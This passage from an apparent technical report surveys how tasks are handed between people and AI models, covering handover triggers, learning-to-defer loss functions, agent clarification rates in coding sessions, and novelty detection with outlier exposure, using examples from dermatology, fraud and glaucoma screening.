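Generative AI may make metaknowledge worse. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and AI, cites research in which people who relied more on AI became less accurate at detecting its errors but no less confident. People who knew more about AI were also worse at judging their own performance. Designers have done little to compensate for this. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human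 partner.

### Whether the result extends to novel cases

The delegation experiment shows that the AI judged difficulty better than people did. It doesn't show that the AI would notice a novel case, because every image belonged to a category on which it had been trained. The AI's top probability averaged 0.769 across the 100 images, and it classified 77 correctly, so its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024), a study of drug discovery, cautions against assuming that AI confidence is generally this accurate, since models can be overconfident. Under the delegation rule that worked well in this experiment, a model that was confident about a scar would keep the case.

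The AI's delegation was also calculated after the experiment, using answers from people who had classified all 100 images in random order, easy ones included. Nobody worked through a queue of only the images that were hard for the AI. Such a queue might keep people alert or wear them out, and the experiment can't show which.

Fügener and colleagues partly tested unfamiliar conditions by lowering the resolution of the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People working alone scored 48%. In another simulation, the AI handed people the images for which its top probability was below 0.50, and accuracy rose to about 63%, nine points above the AI alone. The researchers found that threshold by trying many values on the results, but every threshold below 0.95 gave higher accuracy than either people or the AI alone.

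This is encouraging for new conditions, at least when the damage lowers the model's confidence. The categories were still familiar, so the test provides no evidence about scars. It also doesn't cover missing information, as with the removed mole.

### When agents stop and people interrupt

Coding agents provide evidence from everyday work in which either side can trigger the handover. The agent can stop to ask a question, and the user can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two in 500,000 sessions of Claude Code. Both became more frequent as tasks became more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in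 practice* reports that users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

In a separate sample of people who had signed up since September 2025, users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

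Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) similarly argues that someone who delegates a lot and takes back control in time may oversee an AI better than someone who delegates little and inspects nothing. There are also more ordinary explanations. New users who approve each step have less need to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to test, which helps people see when an agent has gone wrong.

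Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Complexity is also closer to difficulty than to novelty. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions resemble the case of the removed mole, because the user knew something Claude did not. The common reasons for stopping or interrupting did not include the task being unlike earlier ones.

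How often a model hands over to a person does not show whether it does so at the right times. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a maze in which a model could move its own marker or give the turn to a person with another marker. Either marker could reach the goal. Three capable models involved the person on 78% to 83% of first moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person on roughly 60% to 65% of moves regardless of who was closer. The experiment was small, with four of the researchers as the players, and the model could see the whole map, so it had all the information it needed to judge who was better placed.

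Agents do much worse when they have to discover that a fact is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 software and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value or two conflicting instructions. The agent could fill a gap only by asking a simulated person the right question. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, one of four models tested:

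| | Database tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps it asked about | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Questions that concerned a real gap | 54.3% | 26.3% |
| Tasks solved, with all facts supplied | 90.7% | 69.1% |
| Tasks solved, when it had to ask | 39.3% | 9.4% |

Its miss rate was therefore about 39% on the database tasks and 65% on the software tasks. Another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are out of date. The benchmark still shows that counting questions is a poor way to measure a trigger, because many of the questions had nothing to do with the missing information.

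For long tasks, the agent or a monitor also has to be able to trigger the handover partway through, because many gaps appear only once work is under way. Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps from the task description alone, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. A person who reads each task at the start and then leaves would probably miss many gaps too.

### The trigger rules compared

These choices can lead to different error rates in the running example, where the model misses 30 of the 100 novel cases, the person misses 40, and both miss about 21 if φ is 0.41. Suppose the model falsely flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar cases (the rate used in many detector tests), the person falsely flags 2%, and their false alarms are independent. The chance that both flag a familiar case is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the chance that at least one does is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.069.

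| Who triggers | Novel cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Cases a person must check for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | about 5,000 | 1 in 72 | none |
| Person | 60 | about 2,000 | 1 in 34 | 100,000 |
| Either | 79 | about 6,900 | 1 in 88 | about 95,000 |
| Both | 51 | about 100 | 1 in 3 | about 5,100 |

Letting the person trigger the handover as well as the model catches only nine more novel cases. To find them, the person has to check about 95,000 cases that the model did not flag. At 200 cases a day, that takes more than 50 working days for each extra catch. Even the gain of nine assumes that the person judges each case before seeing the model's answer. If seeing the answer raised the overlap as much as it did in the experiment with Sonnet's suggestions, letting either one trigger the handover would catch about 74 novel cases instead of 79.

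The best choice depends on the cost of a miss relative to the other costs. Let a false alarm cost 1, since a person then decides a case that the model could have handled, and let a quick check for novelty cost 0.1. If a missed novel case costs M, the total is

M × novel cases missed + false alarms + 0.1 × cases checked.

Requiring the person and the model to agree gives the best balance between missed cases and work when M is below about 230. Letting the model trigger alone is best between about 230 and 1,300, and letting either trigger is best above that. Having the person trigger alone is never best, because it misses more cases than having the model trigger alone and takes much more work.

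But if a person handles every case anyway and checking for novelty adds no cost, the model alone is never the cheapest trigger, and letting either the person or the model trigger the handover becomes cheapest once M exceeds about 260. A hospital where a doctor examines every patient can therefore reasonably choose a different arrangement from an online service where most cases never reach a person, even if both use the same model.

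These thresholds assume that a case is decided correctly once it reaches a person. If the person is right only 26% of the time, as the dermatologists were on unseen skin conditions, catching a novel case prevents only about a quarter of the expected loss. With paid checking, a miss would then have to be about 5,000 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify letting either the person or the AI trigger the handover. Giving the person who receives the case better options, such as ordering a tissue sample, could help more than adding another trigger.

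Assuming that false alarms are independent probably makes the rule that both must agree look better than it is. A hard but familiar lesion may look strange to both the person and the model. If their false alarms had a φ of 0.41 as well, both would flag about 1,350 familiar cases instead of 100, and only 1 in 27 of the flags they agreed on would mark a novel case. Letting either trigger the handover would produce about 5,600 false alarms instead of 6,900, because the two would more often flag the same cases. A team should measure this overlap on its own familiar cases, which are plentiful, before it relies on agreement to filter out false alarms.

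In this example, adding a separate monitor to the model would catch nearly as many novel cases as adding the person. Suppose the monitor has the same miss and false alarm rates as the model, and its misses correlate with the model's at a φ of 0.60, the correlation found earlier between two language models' errors. If either the model or the monitor could trigger the handover, they would catch 78 novel cases, one fewer than the model and the person together. They would raise about 9,700 false alarms if those were independent, but nobody would have to look through the other 90,000 cases. This assumes the monitor spots novelty as well as the model does, which a team would have to test.

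### Fitting the trigger to the novelty

When familiar things appear in unfamiliar conditions, a model or monitor is usually the better trigger. It can check every photograph for a change of camera or every document for a change of format. The low-resolution experiment suggests that the model's confidence can also help. Such changes tend to affect many cases at once, so if a clinic buys a new camera, one alarm about the camera is more useful than thousands about its photographs.

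New categories are a stronger reason to let a person trigger the handover as well. If the model is confident about a scar, a rule that requires the model's agreement would prevent the handover, however strange the scar looked to the dermatologist. If the dermatologist already sees every patient, letting either one trigger the handover adds little work. If nobody sees the unflagged cases, it is more practical to add a monitor that uses different features from the model's, although the monitor may also miss a scar that closely resembles a cancer.

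When the model lacks a relevant fact, the trigger should come from whoever has it. In the case of the removed mole, the fact may come from the patient, a nurse or the surgical records, so nobody needs to inspect 100,000 photographs to find it. An intake form could include a question about whether anyone has operated on the spot, and a monitor could send every case with a "yes" to a dermatologist. This works only for gaps the designers have thought of. For other gaps, people who deal with the patient need to be able to trigger a handover regardless of the model's output.

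Letting either the person or the AI trigger a handover catches the most novel cases, but the delays can be a reason not to use this rule. In skin cancer screening, a short wait for a second opinion usually does less harm than a missed melanoma, so the rule is often reasonable. A payment firm that holds up thousands of genuine purchases may prefer to require both to agree and accept more misses. There are fewer options for driverless cars, because a remote assistant can't watch every journey continuously. The car or an onboard monitor has to trigger the handover, and if both miss a novel situation, the assistant may never hear of it.

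## Training a deferral policy on past cases

Learning to defer trains a policy to send a case to a person only when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Suppose past decision records cover three kinds of lesion photograph, and a dermatologist has time to decide 200 of the next 1,000 cases.

| Kind of photograph | Cases | Model right | Dermatologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 200 | 60% | 55% |
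| Lesion partly hidden by hair | 200 | 80% | 95% |
| Other | 600 | 95% | 90% |

The model alone would get 850 cases right. If its confidence matches its accuracy, it is least confident about the blurry photographs. A policy that defers the most uncertain cases would send those to the dermatologist, and the team would get 840 right. Deferring the lesions hidden by hair instead would give 880. With more of the dermatologist's time, the uncertainty policy could defer both groups, but the team would still get only 870 right.

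Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. They tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days that one policy sent for review, so simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

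### What the records must contain

For each past case, Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the input x, the true answer y and the person's answer m. y and m must come from different sources. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes chest X-rays for which y is the consensus of at least three radiologists and m is the answer of another radiologist who took no part in that consensus. If y were that radiologist's own diagnosis, the radiologist would always seem to be right, and the policy would learn to defer every case.

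Records from a deferral system already in use contain the person's answers only for the cases that the system deferred to them. If the person saw the model's output before answering, the records also make the person's errors look more like the model's than they would otherwise be. Collecting new answers avoids both problems but takes experts' time. With several experts, standard training requires an answer from each of them on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses which expert to ask about which case. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

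Another way to save time is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 photographs of everyday objects and none for another 50,000. They trained a model to predict when a typical person would make a mistake, used its predictions in place of the missing answers, and then trained the policy on both sets. The team was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% when they trained the classifier and the model of the person separately. The method worked on photographs of the same ten kinds of object, but the model would have no data for predicting a person's mistakes on other kinds.

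### The system loss

The policy should minimise the team's error rate, which Mozannar and Sontag write as a system loss:

L = average of 1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1].

Here h(x) is the model's answer, r(x) is 1 if the policy defers and 0 if it doesn't, and 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each case therefore adds 1 to the total if the final answer is wrong, whether it came from the model or the human. In the example, deferring the lesions hidden by hair gives a loss of 0.12.

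Networks learn by making small changes to their internal numbers in whichever direction lowers the loss. That doesn't work when the loss is the number of errors, because a tiny change usually alters no decision. The loss stays flat and then jumps, so the training procedure has no direction to follow.

There is probably no clever way around this. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied the simplest version, with two possible answers and straight-line rules for both classifying and deferring. They proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair of rules that does noticeably better than random guessing, even when some pair makes no errors. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a straight line that separates two classes perfectly whenever one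 exists.

### Adding a "defer" class

The usual solution is to minimise a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary classes. All the outputs, including "defer", share a total probability of 1, and the loss for one case is

−log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log p_defer(x).

The term −log p_y(x) is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the network gives more probability to the true answer. The rest of the loss applies only when the person was right, and it shrinks as the network gives more probability to "defer".

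Suppose the network gives a cancerous lesion 0.5 for cancer, 0.2 for benign and 0.3 for "defer". If the dermatologist was wrong, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training moves probability towards "cancer". If the dermatologist was right, the loss also includes −log 0.3 and totals 1.90. Training then favours both "cancer" and "defer", which must share a total probability of 1.

Over many similar cases, the balance depends on how often the person was right. If class k is correct with probability η_k, and the person is right with probability q, the loss is lowest when

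p_k = η_k / (1 + q) and p_defer = q / (1 + q).

For a lesion with a 70% chance of being malignant and a dermatologist who is right 85% of the time, the best outputs are 0.38 for malignant, 0.16 for benign and 0.46 for "defer". The policy picks the largest output, so it defers. Since all the outputs have the same divisor, "defer" is the largest exactly when q (here 0.85) exceeds the model's top probability (here 0.70). This is the team rule from earlier, with no penalty for asking.

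This property makes the loss consistent. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, define consistency as a guarantee that as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the quality of the decisions approaches the best possible. They also point out that consistency does not ensure efficient use of the data, so a consistent method may need far more records than a hospital has.

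The guarantee also assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues built an artificial problem that a pair of straight-line rules could solve perfectly, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair, including those with the guarantee. Their new surrogate succeeds in such cases. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) then found losses that have the original guarantee and are also guaranteed to succeed in such cases.

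### Joint and two-stage training

Mozannar and Sontag's loss trains a network to classify and defer at the same time, which allows the classifier to specialise. They illustrate this with a person who classifies the larger of two groups perfectly and a classifier that can draw only one straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the two groups and separates the classes poorly in both. With joint training, the larger group can be deferred to the person and the line fitted to the smaller one.

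In 200 simulations of such problems, joint training with a modified loss beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The modified loss made the classifier ignore every case the person got right, and it lacks the original loss's consistency guarantee. With the original loss, joint training only matched separate training.

The original loss did better when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, joint training with this loss reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this partly to training one network instead of two.

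A classifier that specialises by leaving one group of cases to the dermatologist will do badly on those cases when the dermatologist is away or when the policy fails to defer one.

In the two-stage policy that DeSalvo and colleagues describe, the team trains the model, freezes it, and then trains a separate rule that assigns each case to an expert, with the model counted as one of the experts. A hospital that bought its model from a vendor has little choice but to work this way. It can also retrain the rule for a new dermatologist without changing the model.

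Training in two stages may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) compares joint and two-stage training with the same loss, using pictures of clothing and simulated specialists. When the classifier and the deferral rule were separate networks, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two methods. Letting the classifier and deferral rule share most of a network, which requires joint training, added less than half a percentage point.

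With a frozen model and few records, a learned policy can do worse than a confidence threshold. In Yu and colleagues' river example, a missed warm day counted as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. Chow's rule, which uses a confidence threshold, had an average loss of 0.42 a day. Two learned policies, trained on 707 days of records, averaged 1.05 and 1.31, both worse than the 1.00 from having a perfect reviewer check every day.

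### Repairs to the loss

One fault in the original loss is that its estimate of the person's accuracy can be impossible. Rearranging the formula for p_defer gives

q = p_defer / (1 − p_defer),

so if the network gives "defer" a probability of 0.6, the person is apparently right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates above 100% for 39.4% of the test images in a simulation. The decision to defer can still be correct in such cases. But a team that wants to weigh the person's advantage against the cost of asking needs a usable value of q.

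Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single set of competing probabilities with separate yes-or-no estimates, one for each class and one for whether the person will be right. The estimate for the person therefore always lies between 0 and 100%. The average gap between the person's estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, even though the researchers had rounded the old method's impossible estimates down to 100%. The new loss is also consistent, and training with it gave similar or better accuracy.

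Another fault appears when asking the person has a cost. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the classifier then underfits, learning its own task less well than it could. This happens because the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss weights each possible answer by the highest cost on that case minus the answer's own cost. Suppose asking costs 0.05 and the person was wrong, so deferring would have cost 1.05. The true answer costs nothing, so it gets a weight of 1.05. Each wrong answer costs 1, so it gets a weight of 0.05 when it should get none.

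With eight skin conditions, the seven wrong answers have a combined weight of 0.35, which is tolerable. With 100 classes, the 99 wrong answers have a combined weight of 4.95, nearly five times that of the true answer. The true answer still has the largest individual weight, so the loss remains consistent, but the classifier needs more data to identify it. The 2024 paper presents a consistent loss that reduces this problem.

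With several experts, underfitting occurs even when there is no penalty for asking them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, attribute this to the usual loss adding a reward for every expert who was right. The divisor 1 + q then becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With one expert who is right 85% of the time, the best outputs for the two classes are 0.49 and 0.05. With 20 such experts, they are 0.050 and 0.006. The order is the same, but the gap is a tenth as wide, so the network can more easily get the order wrong.

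In a test with photographs and simulated experts on dog breeds, going from 4 experts to 20 raised the team's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%. For the version with separate yes-or-no estimates, the error rate rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. Extra experts should not raise the error rate, since a good policy can ignore them. The proposed remedy rewards only one expert per case, the correct expert that the network currently rates highest. With that change, the error rate with 20 experts was 41.3%. The remedy also reduced errors on two datasets with real human experts when there were more than two experts.

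Montreuil and colleagues show that rewarding only the favourite during training lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. In a simulation with a specialist in a rare kind of case, the policy never chose the specialist on cases that both the specialist and a more general expert got right. This is worrying for a team that may meet unusual cases, because such specialists are the most likely to recognise them. Montreuil and colleagues instead use an ordinary classifier plus a separate estimate of each expert's accuracy. Their policy chose the specialist 99.4% of the time in the same simulation. With real human answers about photographs, it was right on 96.2% of images, compared with 94.6% to 96.0% for the other methods, so the gain there was small.

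With separate networks and a single expert, this approach amounts to estimating p and q independently and comparing them, much like the baseline that Mozannar and Sontag tried to improve on in 2020. Later work has explained why mixing the two estimates causes problems, but every version still needs good estimates of both.

### Why a learned policy misjudges novel cases

A learned policy has to base both estimates for a novel case on familiar cases with similar features. Suppose scars start to appear in the opening example. If their features resemble those of the "other" photographs, the policy will estimate that the model is right 95% of the time and the dermatologist 90%, and will leave the scars to the model. If they resemble those of lesions hidden by hair, it will send the scars to the dermatologist.

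Consistency does not ensure that a policy defers novel cases, because the system loss is an average over the training distribution. If that distribution contains no scars, a policy that defers every scar and an otherwise identical one that defers none have the same loss, so if one is optimal, both are. More records of familiar lesions do not change this. Whether the trained policy defers scars depends on incidental features of the network and its training.

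A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to such a change. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations, its error rate rose from 7.3% at the original station to between 34% and 83%, yet Chow's rule deferred only 8% to 36% of days. They also warn that a separately trained estimate of the model's error risk can drift towards low risk on a new river.

The two learned policies deferred 68% to 81% of days at the new stations, and one of them had the lowest cost at two stations. However, they may not have been responding to novelty, because both had cost more than universal review on the original river. When Yu and colleagues required every method to review the same share of days, no method was best throughout.

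The evidence is more encouraging for kinds of case that are rare in the records but not absent. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. The methods deferred about 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare class. In three other tasks, making a class rarer in the training data also increased its share of the deferred cases. One of the three methods was a plain confidence threshold, so the effect does not depend on learning from the person's answers. However, the model still decided more than half of the rare-class cases, and these methods have even less information about a class with no training examples.

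Deferring so many cases of one kind can also change how well people decide them. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies that a policy had deferred. People who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who received a balanced mixture. The researchers suspect that people expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers. If so, a value of q measured on an ordinary mixture of cases will be too high for the mixture the policy sends.

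### Learned deferral and uncertainty on eye images

If a learned policy depends so heavily on its training data, a simple uncertainty threshold might hold up better when cases change. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this idea in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys the eye's nerve fibres.

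The researchers compared two learned methods with five uncertainty thresholds. One learned method trained a single network with a "defer" output, using a loss from Mao and colleagues. The other trained a small second network on the outputs of an ensemble. One threshold used the top class probability, one used disagreement within an ensemble, and three used disagreement among ten variants of a single network, with a different way of producing the variants for each. For one of these three, called SWAG, the researchers recorded how the network's weights varied during training and drew the ten variants from that range.

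As both learned methods deferred more images, their accuracy on the images they kept rose at first, as it should, but it began to fall beyond about 15% deferral for one and 40% for the other. The deferral rate was also hard to set because each rate required retraining with a different penalty for deferring, and slight changes in that penalty led to very different rates.

The two-stage method mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Accuracy on the remaining images fell, even though the method recognised only 44% of glaucoma images when it deferred nothing. This is probably because it deferred the glaucoma images it could recognise and kept the ones it missed.

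Wundram and Baumgartner argue that uncertainty methods avoid such shortcuts because their training does not involve deferral. This may be too generous, since a confidence threshold also deferred far more of the rare class on the chest X-rays. On the eye images, deferring more cases raised accuracy for the top class probability, SWAG and a Bayesian network (which learns a range for each internal number), but steadily lowered it for Monte Carlo dropout. A small change to some thresholds also made the system defer every case.

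The researchers added noise or blur to the test images to imitate unfamiliar conditions. Blur made little difference to most methods, but noise had a larger effect. Both learned methods struggled on the altered images. On noisy images, the two-stage method's accuracy fell at every deferral rate because it kept deferring images it would have classified correctly. Lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the other learned method defer less. SWAG did best overall. The Bayesian network was also robust to noise, but its uncertainty values were so small that setting a threshold would be impractical.

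This is useful evidence that a learned policy may not cope with new conditions, but it comes from only one dataset and two learned methods. The images were artificially damaged, and none showed a disease the models had not been trained to consider. The test set also contained only about 300 images with glaucoma, so the results at high deferral rates may depend on very few of them.

A more basic limit is that the study used no human answers. Both learned methods were trained with a fixed penalty for deferring, as if the doctor were equally reliable on every image, so they could not learn where a doctor is more accurate than the model. That ability is the main reason to prefer learning to defer over a threshold. The results show how well a trained "defer" output identifies the model's own errors, and a policy trained on real doctors' answers might do better or worse.

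Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a camera not used for the original dataset. Every model classified them so poorly that the researchers saw no point in comparing deferral methods. A clinic in that position would do better to stop using the model with the new camera than to adjust its deferral policy.

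## Preparing a policy for kinds of case it has never seen

More records of familiar lesions will not prepare a deferral policy for scars. Before deployment, a team can add a novelty detector to screen cases before they reach the policy, or add stand-ins for novel cases to the training data. If unfamiliar cases are already arriving, the team can also pay people to label some of them.

### A detector in front of the policy

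In the simplest arrangement, a detector checks each case first. If it flags the case, a person decides. Otherwise the learned policy chooses between the person and the model as usual.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues tested this in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), using policies that choose actions, such as which price to offer a customer, and learn from the rewards of past actions. They trained the model and the policy together, then fitted a detector that draws a boundary around the training cases. After deployment, the team collects some outcomes and moves the boundary to where total reward is highest. This adjustment accounts for the possibility that the model still does better than people on mildly unfamiliar cases.

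In one simulation, Gao and colleagues gradually widened the gap between the training cases and the test cases. The table shows the total reward:

| Size of the shift | People alone | Model alone | Learned policy | Learned policy with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

With the largest shift, the detector raised the reward by 12%. With the smallest, the reward was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. People's reward is the same in every row because the simulation assumed that the shift did not affect them.

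Gao and colleagues also trained a model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with simulated people who were equally good at both. The model alone earned 6,083 and the learned policy 19,912. Adding the detector raised the total to 43,066, exactly what people earned alone, because the system sent them every case. The same happened with real answers from five people who had labelled text from biomedical journals.

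Deferring every case was the right decision in both experiments, but a system that defers every case has not identified the novel ones. The system also relied on outcomes from the new setting to place the boundary. A team with those outcomes could directly compare people's performance with the model's and switch the model off.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its epistemic uncertainty. Pearson's (2024) master's thesis of the same title details the method and applies it to fraud in bank account applications. For each class, fraudulent and legitimate, the system estimates how densely the training cases lie around a new application. It sets a cut-off for each class using held-out familiar applications. If an application's density is below both cut-offs, it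 resembles neither known fraud nor known legitimate applications, so the system sends it to the analyst with the best average record among those with capacity left. The learned policy assigns the other applications.

Pearson also tried a version that adjusts gradually instead of switching. As applications get less like the training data, this version moves the model's probabilities towards 50% and each analyst's estimated accuracy towards that analyst's average.

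The test used synthetic applications that a first model had already marked as suspicious. Pearson added random noise to 20% of them, and five simulated analysts decided 40% of the total. Accepting a fraudulent application cost 1 and rejecting an honest one cost 0.056. These are the average costs per 100 applications:

| Noise added | Detector, then learned policy | Gradual version | Learned policy alone | Detector alone | Random deferral |
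|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| To everything, low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| To everything, high | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Putting the detector first cut the cost of the learned policy by 18% under high noise but made no difference when only the numbers were noisy. The gradual version did worse under high noise because it never put the model's chance of being right below 50%. When analysts were short of time, it could therefore leave a strange application with the model and give the analysts a familiar one on which they had a larger advantage over the model. On unaltered applications, the gradual version also increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 5.6% to 7.6%. Pearson attributes this to familiar cases at the edges of the data, for which it also lowered the model's confidence.

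The simulation favoured the analysts. Pearson generated their answers by taking the true label and sometimes flipping it, while the model did no better than guessing on the applications with high noise. A real analyst would see the same scrambled income and age as the model. The experiment is good evidence that the detector can find altered applications and that switching to analysts helps if people can handle those applications, but it assumed that they can.

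### Training on stand-ins for novelty

A detector fitted only to familiar cases has no examples of what it should flag. Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, supplies some. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that outliers like those a system will meet are hard to find, so designers substitute a large, varied collection of other data. Even this substitute can be difficult to collect. A factory can easily record its machines running normally, for example, but it will have few recordings of defective ones.

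The classifier keeps its usual classes and trains on both kinds of data. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the general form of the loss:

L = average classification loss on familiar cases + λ · average outlier loss on stand-ins.

The weight λ sets how much the stand-ins matter. A common outlier loss for K classes is

−(1/K) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K),

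which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Suppose a classifier for eight skin conditions sees a photograph of a dog and gives one condition 0.93 and the others 0.01 each. The outlier loss is 4.04. If it gives every condition 0.125, the loss falls to its minimum of 2.08.

If what the model learned from the stand-ins generalized to scars, its top probability for a scar would drop from 0.95 to about 0.125, and the team rule would pass the scar to a dermatologist. The stand-ins would have corrected p, the model's chance of being right, but they contain no information about q, the dermatologist's chance of being right.

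Designers can instead add an "unknown" class and train the model to use it for the stand-ins. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two methods on plant diseases. It treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on what is achievable, because that method assumes designers know the novel cases in advance and have labelled them.

A large set of stand-ins does not guarantee that a system will detect novel cases. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test that used 100 categories of photograph as familiar cases and 800 others as stand-ins. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, 69% of novel images also passed. A modified method reduced this to 64%, but its AUROC was worse.

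The choice of stand-ins can matter more than their number. *RODEO* (2025) compares random noise, everyday photographs from ImageNet, and images generated to suit each task. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unusual images:

| Familiar images | Noise | Everyday photographs | Generated for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.601 | 0.900 | 0.994 |
| CT scans of the head | 0.590 | 0.618 | 0.873 |
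| MRI scans of the brain | 0.453 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
| Industrial products | 0.419 | 0.646 | 0.615 |

For CT scans, everyday photographs were barely more useful than noise, probably because training favours whatever feature most easily separates the stand-ins from the familiar cases. A network can distinguish a head scan from a photograph of a dog by colour and background, without learning anything about brains. An abnormal scan has the same colour and background as a normal one, so the network treats it as familiar. A skin classifier trained with dogs and furniture as stand-ins could likewise learn to treat any image of skin as familiar, including images of scars.

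*GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of this bias towards the kinds of outlier seen in training. Li and colleagues' "anything else" class of cups and skyscrapers worked for bottles but not for hamsters, and they found a similar pattern with outlier exposure. It improved detection on most of their tests with new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they had used as stand-ins. It also lowered accuracy on familiar categories in changed conditions by more than 10%, which makes it a poor choice for a clinic that changes its cameras more often than it sees a new disease.

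*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It describes a detector trained on street photographs with artificial objects painted into them. The objects came from 90 categories, 20 of which also occurred in the test images. Detection was worse without the overlapping categories, but the paper attributes the decline to less variety in training and concludes that the detector generalises to unseen objects. A quarter of the artificial objects provided most of the benefit. The painting needed care because it could also alter familiar objects nearby, and the detector would then learn to treat those as novel.

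Held-out categories can provide more realistic stand-ins for novel cases. For example, a team with data on eight skin conditions trains the model on seven and records how the model and the dermatologists classify cases of the eighth. It repeats this for each condition and trains the deferral policy on all eight sets of records. Unlike photographs of dogs, these records include the dermatologists' answers, so the policy can learn about q as well as p.

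The method assumes that the next new condition will differ from the eight known ones much as those eight differ from each other. Its estimate of q is also likely to be too high, because the dermatologists know all eight conditions well but may never have seen the new one.

### Buying labels where they help most

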